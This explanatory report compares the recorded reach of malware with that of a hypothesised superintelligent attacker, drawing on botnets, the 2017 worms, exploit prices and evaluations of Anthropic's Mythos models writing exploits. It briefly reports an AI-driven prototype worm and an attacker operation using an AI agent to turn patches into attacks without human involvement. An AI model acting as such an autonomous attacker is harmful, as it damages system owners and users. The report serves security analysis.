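# Practical reach of malicious software compared with hypothesised superintelligent attackers

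## Malware, attackers and the inputs an attack needs

Malware is software written to act against the interests of a computer's owner or user. Criminals use it for extortion and fraud, and to rent out other people's machines. States use it for spying and, less often, sabotage. Decades of recorded attacks show in some detail how far attackers get and what stops them.

That record bears on a dispute about how much of an attacker's success comes from intelligence. AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in real software, and some writers imagine a much stronger *superintelligent attacker*, a hypothetical AI system far better than the best human teams at every intellectual part of an attack. Some expect such an attacker to take over nearly any networked system. Others expect it to be held back by the other things an attack needs, such as access, servers, staff, money and time.

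### The basic terms

Whether a program is malware depends partly on who uses it and for what. NIST, the US standards institute, lists over a dozen official definitions, most of which concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system (whether its data stay secret, correct and accessible to the people who need them). Zeltser's *What is Malware?* defines it more simply as code that someone uses to perform malicious actions, and notes that a person or organisation is usually behind it.

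In November 2026 Google announced that it and its partners had shut down XCPE, a *botnet* (a set of hijacked devices under one controller) of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. The security journalist Krebs (2026) reported in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that the malware on the boxes secretly rented out each household's internet connection to strangers and carried out advertising fraud. Google holds the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong Technology of China, responsible. The controller sent instructions from *command-and-control servers*, and Google took legal action to take down those servers and their web domains. The malware remains on the boxes, but its operators can no longer direct it.

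A *worm* is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. Many early worms travelled by email and needed the recipient to open an attachment. WannaCry, which encrypted files on computers around the world in 2017, spread without any action by users. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research institute GovAI, ranks WannaCry and NotPetya, another 2017 worm, as plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks so far.

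Worms and human intruders often get in through a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, also counts unexpected interactions between systems. The botnet Kimwolf spread through such an interaction. Devices in a home normally sit behind a router and cannot be reached from the internet. But some TV boxes ran software for residential proxy services, which route a paying customer's traffic through somebody else's home connection, and a weakness in those services let Kimwolf's operators reach other Android devices on the same home network. According to Krebs, Kimwolf infected millions of TV boxes almost overnight. NIST's *vulnerability* entry also includes weak security procedures, so a help desk that resets passwords without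 checking who is calling has a vulnerability too.

An *exploit* is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. Halstead and Righetti note that finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate tasks that require different skills. Attackers often have to chain several exploits together. The exploits in WannaCry and NotPetya came from the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both attacks used them within two months.

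A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. For example, a spy service might exploit a flaw in a document reader that the maker does not know about. Even after a fix is released, attackers can still exploit the flaw against anyone who has not installed it.

*Privilege* is the permission a user or program has to do things on a machine. Its levels rise from an app confined to its own compartment, through an ordinary user and an administrator, to the system itself. XCPE's main component ran at the top level. According to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), it switched off Google's built-in malware check and reinstalled itself from a protected part of storage after a restart, so deleting the app did not clean the box. Halstead and Righetti use the term *elite exploit* for one that needs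 no action by the user, remotely gives administrator privileges or higher, and works against more than ten million systems.

### The stages of an attack

Most attacks have five stages. The attacker finds a flaw or a password, enters a machine, spreads or moves to others, keeps control of them, and produces some effect.

The search covers people as well as software, including who works at the target, what programs they use and whose email addresses appear in conference programmes. Entry happens when the attacker's code first runs or the attacker logs in. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, reports that email attachments, websites and USB sticks were the most common delivery methods that analysts at the arms maker Lockheed Martin saw well-resourced intruders use from 2004 to 2010. From the first machine, a worm copies itself to others, while a human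 intruder works towards the important ones, collecting passwords and gaining privileges on the way. Keeping control means surviving restarts, staying unnoticed and maintaining a connection to the command-and-control server. The effect is whatever the attacker set out to achieve, such as encrypting files or copying out messages, and the *payload* is the part of the malware that produces it.

Two well-known schemes divide the same sequence more finely. Hutchins and colleagues split an intrusion into seven phases and called them a "kill chain", a phrase borrowed from US military targeting doctrine. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues attackers' techniques under fourteen headings in its *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*. These phases and headings correspond roughly to the five stages as follows.

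| Stage | Kill chain phases | MITRE headings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw or password | Reconnaissance, weaponization | Reconnaissance, resource development |
| Entry | Delivery, exploitation | Initial access, execution |
| Spread or movement | Part of "actions on objectives" | Privilege escalation, credential access, discovery, lateral movement |
| Keeping control | Installation, command and control | Persistence, defense evasion, command and control |
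| Effect | Actions on objectives | Collection, exfiltration, impact |

The order is loose in practice, since an intruder usually secures the first machine before trying a second. Some steps can also take much more effort than others. The malware on Videostrong's boxes spread through ordinary retail sales, so Videostrong did not have to break into anything. It needed only a gap in Google's testing of new devices, and it got round the tests by not loading the malware until a customer first switched the box on. Synthient, a start-up that tracks proxy providers, found the same malware on another company's brand of box, which had become popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it in 2023.

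Attackers tend to have to keep fighting defenders for control of infected machines. In December 2025 defenders targeted the servers behind the Kimwolf botnet. By early February Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had found a new variant whose developers had added a function in direct response. In March the US authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets.

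Hutchins and colleagues kept the word "chain" because one broken link stops the whole attack. They argue that a zero-day improves only one link, and that it fails if the intruder sends it from a server the defenders already watch. They illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a zero-day in what they had caught. In March the intruders returned with new packaging and new delivery servers, which got past the defences that had worked in December. But they reused the exploit, and the attempt failed. By June the defenders could detect and block the intruders at every phase from packaging to command and control.

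That argument applies to single attempts against an attentive defender, and the March attempt got as far as it did because the intruders had changed more than one link. According to the paper, intruders can be expected to leave something unchanged because an intrusion is only economical if they reuse tools and infrastructure. If rebuilding everything each time became cheap, defenders would lose much of this advantage.

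### Five measures of reach

*Reach* is what an attack achieves. It has five measures: the number of machines controlled, the speed, the duration, the value of the systems entered, and the damage done or income earned. An attack often ranks high on one measure and low on another, so a single figure for its size can be badly misleading.

The four botnets seized in March 2026 (Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad) held more than three million devices between them, mostly things like web cameras, video recorders and home routers. They were used for denial of service, which means flooding a target with traffic until it stops responding, and some of the floods reached a record of about 30 terabits per second. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that Aisuru alone issued over 200,000 attack commands,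 and that some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars. It gives no total for the losses, which could be large across hundreds of thousands of attacks, but the harm per device was evidently small.

By contrast, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) covers espionage by a suspected Chinese state-linked group that Google has tracked since 2017 and that targeted telecommunications companies and governments. TechRadar's *Google takes down telecom hackers using Sheets and SaaS apps* counts 53 affected organisations in 42 countries since 2023 and reports that the attackers sent instructions to their malware through Google Sheets. That is far fewer than three million, but a telephone company carries other people's communications, so a spy who can stay inside one for years has little need to infect a million consumer devices.

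WannaCry's code contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after about seven hours, but Halstead and Righetti still estimate the damage at around $1 billion. They estimate about $10 billion for NotPetya, although its Russian makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. They think worse versions of either, needing only modest changes to the code, could have cost something like $100 billion. These are order-of-magnitude estimates based on thin evidence.

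Economic damage is also an incomplete measure of an attack's effects. Halstead and Righetti judge that Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, did fairly limited economic damage but may have had important geopolitical effects. They class the Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid with Stuxnet as attacks that do physical damage. A count of compromised machines would not show that access to one control room can matter more than control of a million home devices.

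### What an attack consumes

An *input* is anything an attack uses up or depends on. Skill is the obvious one, and exploits are the product of skill that attackers discuss most. An attack also needs access (a password, an insider, a place in the supply chain), tools such as the malware itself, infrastructure (servers, web domains and hijacked devices), staff, money and time. MITRE's separate heading for resource development reflects how much attackers have to build, buy or steal before they interact with the target.

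Many of these inputs are for sale. The operators of the four botnets sold other criminals access to their hijacked devices, and Videostrong sold access to its customers' TV boxes to affiliates who loaded their own malware. An attacker who lacks one input can therefore sometimes trade another for it, but one who pays with money still has to get that money.

The scarce input depends on the attack. For worms that destroy or encrypt data, Halstead and Righetti think the bottleneck is the elite exploit, which is often ten or more times harder to produce than anything else such a worm needs. The experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed, though there were only about twenty of them. The best evidence is the 2017 leak, which suddenly made scarce exploits available to everyone and was followed within weeks by two enormous worm attacks. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because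 states have been behind the recent major worm attacks, and their other resources may also have mattered. The same report says that espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure depend on a much broader set of capabilities, so a supply of exploits would help them less.

"Intelligence" here means the ability to discover flaws and routes, plan an attack, adapt when something fails, and persuade people to click or disclose information. Conventional malware is weakest at adapting. After the action against their servers, Kimwolf's developers had to write a new version themselves. Scientific American reported on a prototype worm driven by an AI model and confined to an isolated virtual environment. A researcher quoted in the article says earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while this one can learn.

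Having passwords, servers and money is separate from being intelligent. A clever attacker may well be able to get all three by deception, theft or trade, but getting each one is a further step that takes time and can fail. Videostrong's botnet depended on a factory and a retail business, which intelligence cannot supply directly.

Software can work around the clock and in many copies. In his 2021 essay *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier expected AI to change the speed, scale and scope of hacking. He also expected it to favour defenders in the long run, since makers can repair software before they release it, but only after a dangerous period in which the old flaws remain. He set aside any runaway growth in machine intelligence, so his forecast does not settle what a superintelligent attacker could do.

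### Kinds of attacker

Human attackers differ in how many of these inputs they can combine, and their budgets differ by factors of thousands. A lone hacker may be a hobbyist with a few days to spare or a professional who works for weeks with their own equipment. A criminal group can put about ten experienced people on one operation for months, with substantial infrastructure already in place, but it needs the attack to make money. A state service also has legal cover and can intercept communications, and the few most capable services have access they have built up over decades. Halstead and Righetti's respondents guessed that there are about a million hobbyists worldwide and about five states in that top group.

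## Finding software flaws and turning them into exploits

Intelligence should matter more at this stage than at any other, because an attacker needs only a computer and a copy of the software to search for flaws, and can fail many times without the target noticing.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Most mistakes in code are useless to an attacker. Outside input may never reach the faulty code, or may only make the program stop. The attacker must first find an input that triggers the flaw. Researchers call this input a *proof of concept*, and often it only crashes the program. The attacker must then turn the crash into something more controlled, such as reading memory that the program should protect, and build on that until the machine runs the attacker's own code. In a modern browser, this code starts inside a *sandbox*, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. Escaping the sandbox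 takes another flaw, and gaining administrator privileges may take a third.

An exploit that works in a laboratory can still fail on other people's machines. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, so buyers of exploits care a lot about stability. A recent flaw in Java, a platform that runs many business servers, for example, affects only servers with certain recent processors, and an idle server may not be vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The research firm Calif built a working exploit, but each target needs its own setup.

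Writing exploits has long been harder than finding flaws. *Fuzzers*, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes, partly automated the search for flaws years ago, but people still wrote most exploits by hand. Software makers also kept adding defences, such as sandboxes, that made exploitation harder. EternalBlue, the NSA exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya, gave full control of a Windows machine on its own. Halstead and Righetti cite a Google estimate that this now takes a chain of three or four exploits. Until early 2026, the best AI models were likewise good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

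### What exploits cost human attackers

The most detailed figures on human exploit developers come from the American research institute RAND. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart analysed about 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which they obtained from an unnamed source. The median time to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. The security news site Threatpost reported that 71 per cent took about a month or less, and that the slowest took two and a half years.

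The three-week figure covers only exploits that professional developers finished, which may help explain why it seems short for the harder half of the job. It excludes the time they spent looking for the flaw, and it provides little information about the flaws they gave up on.

The exploits also lasted 6.9 years on average before a repair or software upgrade made them useless, The Intercept (2017) reported. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted about ten years or more. Severe flaws disappeared no sooner than minor ones, and flaws in widely used programs no sooner than those in obscure ones. A careful spy service can therefore pay for the skill once and use the resulting exploit for years.

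Ablon and Bogart concluded that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. They put the cost of developing one at very roughly $30,000. Elite exploits cost far more. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost the NSA between $180,000 and $910,000 in 2012 dollars, assuming that between one and five people worked on it for a year. The true figure could well be higher, since they could not count failed searches.

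Market prices are higher still. Brokers who resell exploits to governments offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite one. One of them, Crowdfense, raised its highest advertised price from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. Software makers pay $100,000 to $1 million for the most serious flaws in a single device or system. Spyware companies charge states $100,000 to $800,000 for each phone they infect, and keep the exploit.

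These prices are an imperfect guide to difficulty. They can rise because exploits have become harder to write or because there is more to steal with them. They can also be too low, because buyers cannot test an exploit without learning how it works, so they offer less to allow for the many bad ones on sale. Still, Halstead and Righetti make the good point that if even a small share of the world's lone hackers could write elite exploits, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

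If Halstead and Righetti's estimates are right, mid-range attackers seem to lack the small number of very skilled people needed to produce an elite exploit, rather than the money. A criminal team with ten experienced people and a million dollars could pay for the labour that went into EternalBlue, yet they give such a team only a 1 to 10 per cent chance of producing an elite exploit in a year. They give the most capable states more than 90 per cent.

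Zero-days of any kind are also uncommon in recorded attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google, 2026) counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google could link 42 of the 90 to a particular attacker. Commercial spyware companies had definitely or probably used 18 of those 42, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. So a good part of the known zero-day use came from states and police forces that had bought the capability from such companies.

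The counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, often late. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported Google's finding that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been using a zero-day in VMware's server-management software since at least early September 2026, more than two months before the fix.

Elite exploits are a tiny part of the total. Halstead and Righetti had an AI model sort Google's public list of zero-days, and it found about four elite ones from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Nobody has independently checked its sorting, and the numbers are too small to draw firm conclusions from the rise. The makers were the United States and its allies, spyware companies such as NSO Group, and one prize-winning researcher, Orange Tsai, with no ordinary criminals among them.

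### The 2017 leak as a natural experiment

Halstead and Righetti argue that elite exploits are the main bottleneck for destructive worms because everything else such a worm needs is comparatively cheap. Criminals sell payloads like those in WannaCry and NotPetya for about $1,000, and the other software in the two attacks was free. If that is right, anyone with an elite exploit should be close to having a destructive worm.

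The NSA had been spying with the exploit EternalBlue since 2012 or earlier. When the agency realised that the Shadow Brokers had stolen it, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and several other exploits, which made them available to many people. North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry, launched on 12 May, and Russia used it in NotPetya, launched on 27 June. These are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use.

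An early version of WannaCry that researchers found on 9 February could not spread. Its makers evidently had much of the worm but lacked the exploit. Within a month after the exploit leaked, they had a version that spread worldwide.

Any capable programmer could tell from Microsoft's patch which code had been faulty, and about 400 million machines had been vulnerable before its release. But no worm appeared in the month between the patch and the leak. Knowing where the flaw was helped attackers much less than having the finished exploit, although Russia's hackers may have had the stolen tools since February.

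North Korea and Russia may have used the leaked exploits because they could not write such exploits themselves. Alternatively, at least one of them may have had its own but not wanted to use it in a worm, since a noisy attack exposes the exploit and ends its use for spying. The leaked exploits were already public and Microsoft had already repaired the flaws, so using them did not give away a secret. Halstead and Righetti do not choose between these explanations, but they think that Russia probably could write elite exploits and that North Korea probably could not.

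Making EternalBlue took rare skill, but using it took much less, because an exploit is a file that works for anyone who has a copy. An attacker who cannot write an exploit can steal one, buy one or wait for a leak. An AI model that writes good exploits would be another source. If exploits became easy to replace, states would also have less reason to hold them in reserve.

Many hobbyists and criminals could download the leaked NSA tools, but none launched a worm that did damage comparable to WannaCry or NotPetya before most machines were patched. One anonymous developer released EternalRocks, a worm that contained seven of the tools, more than WannaCry used. It had no destructive payload, and the developer withdrew it after press attention. WannaCry was full of mistakes, although a state had made it. NotPetya started from hijacked Ukrainian accounting software and also used passwords it collected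 to enter patched machines.

The gap in effort between the exploit and the rest of the work may also be smaller than the argument needs. Halstead and Righetti guess that WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months and, on their assumptions about staff, that EternalBlue took between 12 and 60. These ranges overlap, and their middle values differ by a factor of three. They admit that the size of the gap is unclear, and that a worm could avoid the bottleneck by combining many weaker exploits, each easier to find. The leak is strong evidence that a ready-made exploit helps a capable team enormously, but weaker evidence that it would help a lone amateur as much.

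### What AI models have changed

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave each copy of the model an isolated computer containing a program's source code and prompted it in one paragraph to find a vulnerability. The copies started from different files so that they would not all find the same flaw, and a final copy filtered out trivial results.

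The largest change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These exploits targeted the engine alone, which is easier than breaking into a complete browser with its sandbox. But Carlini and colleagues report that the model also wrote an exploit that chained four flaws and escaped a browser's sandboxes. Anthropic employees with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

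Mythos Preview did not always succeed in exploiting the flaws it found. It found a serious flaw in a program that separates customers sharing a cloud computer, but could not produce a working exploit. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which the team thought would be hard to exploit.

These claims are Anthropic's account of its own product, and it could give details of very few of the flaws because software makers had not yet repaired the rest. Two academic tests partly check the claims. In ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, a model receives a known flaw in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome, along with the code that repaired it, and must produce an exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model gained full control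 for any flaw under the same conditions, though one did for two flaws with its own special harness. Anthropic ran the test on its own models, and the researchers then verified the results.

The other test, ExploitGym, has 898 known flaws and allows up to two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, a tenfold improvement in a few months. But it still failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws, and the main test had some of the usual protections switched off.

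The searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or less than $1,000 per finding. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash the machine over the network, but not take control of it. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against quoting that number, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

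#### Claims and checks

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to the model so that they could repair their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by May 2026. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

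Anthropic also searched open-source software and hired outside security firms to examine the findings. The model did somewhat better in the early reviews than in later ones. In April, the reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. By May, they and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real flaws, but only 62 per cent deserved the rating. Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals as of 2 November, for all its models and all levels of severity.

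| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms judged real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received reports of | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired | 629 |

The firms judged 94 per cent of what they reviewed to be real. That share includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer sees no reason to fix. It excludes the 3,225 reports sent straight to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic itself suggests the number of repairs as a more reliable but slow guide to impact.

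The harshest outside assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, could trace 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. It counts only 217 repairs because it relies on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers can also judge reports much less favourably than hired reviewers do. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 reports published from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six as low severity, as Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also reports.

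VulnCheck is right that most of the headline figure of 37,966 is unreviewed. Its other main argument, that the danger is exaggerated because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, is weaker because attackers use very few published flaws of any kind. Of roughly 95,000 flaws added to the catalogue in 2026, about 200 had reached the US government's list of known exploited flaws by mid-November, according to Hackaday. That is 0.2 per cent, compared with 0.45 per cent of Anthropic's, though VulnCheck uses a different list. Flaws that defenders find first and report are also a poor test of what an attacker could do with the same model.

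The fixes that large software makers release are better evidence that AI has changed the search for flaws, because these companies have no reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in their own products. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025. Hackaday reports that it fixed nearly 1,000 in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, and that it credits AI models for the volume. One Chrome release that autumn fixed more than 200 flaws. Attackers were already using only one of the flaws in Microsoft's October batch and one in November's.

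Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 10 November 2026 and reported that it finds vulnerabilities better than its predecessors (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). This is again the developer's own claim. Help Net Security reported that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant had found attackers running at least one operation in which an AI agent turns newly released patches into working attacks with no human involved. By contrast, Microsoft's March 2017 patch had not been enough for attackers to produce a worm.

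It is still unclear whether AI has removed the elite-exploit bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti's threshold is a model that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, write an elite exploit within three months. They think no public model had met this threshold when they wrote, because Anthropic had not released Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

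### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

If AI finds flaws this quickly, defenders might find them all before attackers do, depending on how many there are. If flaws are *sparse*, each repair noticeably reduces the number left for attackers, and enough searching will find them all. If they are *dense*, attackers can always find another.

Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about how plentiful software flaws are. In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla studied public records of flaws in several operating systems and saw no clear sign that finding and fixing them had reduced the supply. In 2014 the security analyst Daniel Geer proposed that the US government buy every flaw on the market and publish it, but he acknowledged that this would work only if flaws were not plentiful. Schneier thought that same year that they probably were, so American and Chinese spies would mostly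 find different flaws.

Researchers can estimate how many flaws a piece of software contains by checking how often two searchers find the same ones. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If one search finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* are the same, the total is about *a* × *b* / *c*. If each search finds 100 flaws, the estimated total is 2,000 when five are the same and 500 when 20 are.

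Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in their collection in a given year, which suggests a large supply of flaws. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris studied a different set of flaws the same year, mostly in browsers and phones, and found that 15 to 20 per cent had a second discoverer within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, a government agency that honestly weighs keeping a flaw secret against disclosing it will seldom disclose it.

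The fish method assumes that searches are independent, but two people who use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the supply of flaws look smaller than it is. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where another researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, Hackaday reports.

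Similarly, the number of duplicates on Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November 2026. VulnCheck puts that at 4.4 per cent of all findings, but most findings are still unreviewed, so nobody could have marked them as duplicates yet. The duplicates would be more than a fifth of the 7,349 findings on the public ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, which may partly explain the sudden jump.

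After Mozilla fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, a better model found more than ten times as many two browser versions later. Firefox 160, released in November, still fixed almost 100. How many flaws turn up seems to depend on how capable the searcher is. Defenders can fix everything today's models can find and still leave plenty for a stronger model, which is a problem if attackers get that model first. Programmers also keep writing new code with new mistakes. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect, as Schneier did in 2021, that AI will favour defenders in the end.

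Minor flaws seem common in almost all software. Flaws that give a stranger full control of a widely used system seem much rarer, judging by their prices and by the thousand runs on OpenBSD that produced nothing worse than a crash. An elite exploit now usually needs three or four flaws that work together, and fixing any one of them breaks the exploit. Defenders could therefore make elite exploits scarce long before fixing every flaw.

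Maintainers would have to repair flaws much faster than they do now. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. By November, maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Users then have to install the repair, and attackers can exploit the flaw until they do. When criminals and a hacking group with Chinese-language tools began exploiting a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH in November, the US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix.

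## Getting in with stolen passwords, deception and old flaws

Most intruders get into an organisation by logging in with somebody else's password, talking an employee into helping them, or exploiting a flaw that the software's maker fixed long ago. They don't need to discover anything new about the software. Two annual surveys of real break-ins, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), show how common each method is.

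| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by email (Verizon also counts text messages) | 16% | 6% |
| Stolen passwords | 13% | 9% |
| Deceiving someone in live conversation (Mandiant: by telephone) | 6% | 11% |
| Taking over another group's foothold | not listed | 10% |

Exploits lead both lists, and their share in Verizon's rose from 20 per cent the year before. But more than two thirds of the intrusions in each survey began some other way. Many intruders who used an exploit used one that others had already used. In early 2025 at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before the company released a fix, and six more started afterwards, by Mandiant's count.

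The two surveys draw on different samples. Verizon, a telecommunications company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. Its 2026 survey covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, many gathered in bulk from public extortion campaigns. Mandiant counts only its own investigations during 2025 in which it could identify how the attackers got in.

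Verizon and Mandiant also sort cases differently. Verizon leaves misuse by insiders out of its count of ways in, while Mandiant includes it, at 6 per cent. When one gang takes over another's foothold, Mandiant records the takeover as the way in, whereas Verizon looks for the earliest step it can establish. The methods attackers use also vary with the type of system. SecurityWeek reports that in Mandiant's cloud cases, exploits accounted for only 6 per cent of intrusions and telephone deception for 23 per cent.

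Verizon's figure of 13 per cent understates the importance of stolen passwords. It fell from 22 per cent a year earlier partly because Verizon started to count live deception as a separate way in. Without that change, it would have been 16 per cent. The figure also covers only how intruders first got in. They used stolen passwords at some point in 39 per cent of breaches, often after getting in by other means.

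### Buying a way in

An attacker with money but little skill can buy entry from an *access broker*, a criminal who breaks into organisations and sells the access to others. In the offers Verizon examined, an ordinary user's account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. The most common product, at 44 per cent, was a login to a company's VPN, which staff use to reach its network from outside. By comparison, RAND roughly estimated that developing a single zero-day cost $30,000, and an elite exploit sells for millions.

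Those prices are medians, and the most expensive administrator accounts cost far more. Buyers can also only buy the access on offer. An extortionist will take any company with money, but a spy who wants one particular ministry may find nothing for sale.

Some gangs have turned this trade into a standing partnership. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Google's summary of Mandiant's findings, reports that the median time between a break-in and its hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs its partner's malware during the initial infection, so the partner can start at once. A superintelligent attacker could hardly make the hand-over faster. In 30 per cent of the ransomware cases (attacks that encrypt files and demand payment), attackers got in through another group's earlier break-in. That was twice the share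 in 2024.

Many stolen passwords come from *infostealers*, malware that copies saved logins from an infected computer. Criminals sell the data from each machine as a *log*, and buyers search the logs for company accounts. Verizon found that 73 per cent of ransomware victims had a password leak within the year, and that half of those had one in the 95 days before the attack. But small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, or one about every 52 days, and large ones had about 20, so a leak in the previous 95 days would be common even if leaks had nothing to do with ransomware.

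Criminals can also buy infected home computers in bulk from pay-per-install services, which Caballero and colleagues studied in 2011. The customer supplies the malware and pays for each computer the service installs it on. Videostrong had much the same arrangement with its affiliates.

Mandiant found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their passwords. North Korea gets its own IT workers hired under false or stolen identities, so their employers give them accounts. In Mandiant's cases, these workers went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

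### Flaws that stay open after a fix

Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws they have most reason to repair, those on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. In 2025 the organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws on their systems, down from 38 per cent in 2024. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

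The main cause seems to be volume. The typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11. In more than a billion scanning records, Verizon found that 60 to 70 per cent of cases were still open after a week in every year since 2022, despite new tools and official pressure. In 2025, 35 per cent were still open four weeks after detection. About 9 per cent looked likely to stay open indefinitely.

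Attackers are much quicker. Kutscher finds that, on average, they first exploit a flaw about seven days before its fix is released. This average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could make it much earlier. It also counts flaws rather than victims, so it doesn't show that most victims were attacked before they could have protected themselves.

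Attackers keep using old flaws for years. Of the 991 listed flaws with recent signs of exploitation, nearly half showed activity on almost every day of the year, and four fifths of those had been public since before 2024. Access brokers were still selling entry through well-known flaws in Microsoft's email server two to three years after the flaws were published.

Greater intelligence would help an attacker here mainly by shortening the time from a fix's release to a working exploit, but the benefit is limited by how long the defender takes to install the fix. As a rough example, suppose the defender takes 43 days and the attacker takes 22 days to write the exploit, the median in RAND's collection. The attacker then has three weeks to use it. Writing the exploit in one day would double that to six weeks, and writing it in one second would add only another day. The defender's delay depends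 on staff, testing and the cost of shutting systems down, which the attacker's speed does not change.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

An attacker can also get in by becoming a trusted member of a software project. XZ Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux systems. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. The Intercept (2024) reported that someone using the name Jia Tan had been contributing to the project since at least late 2021.

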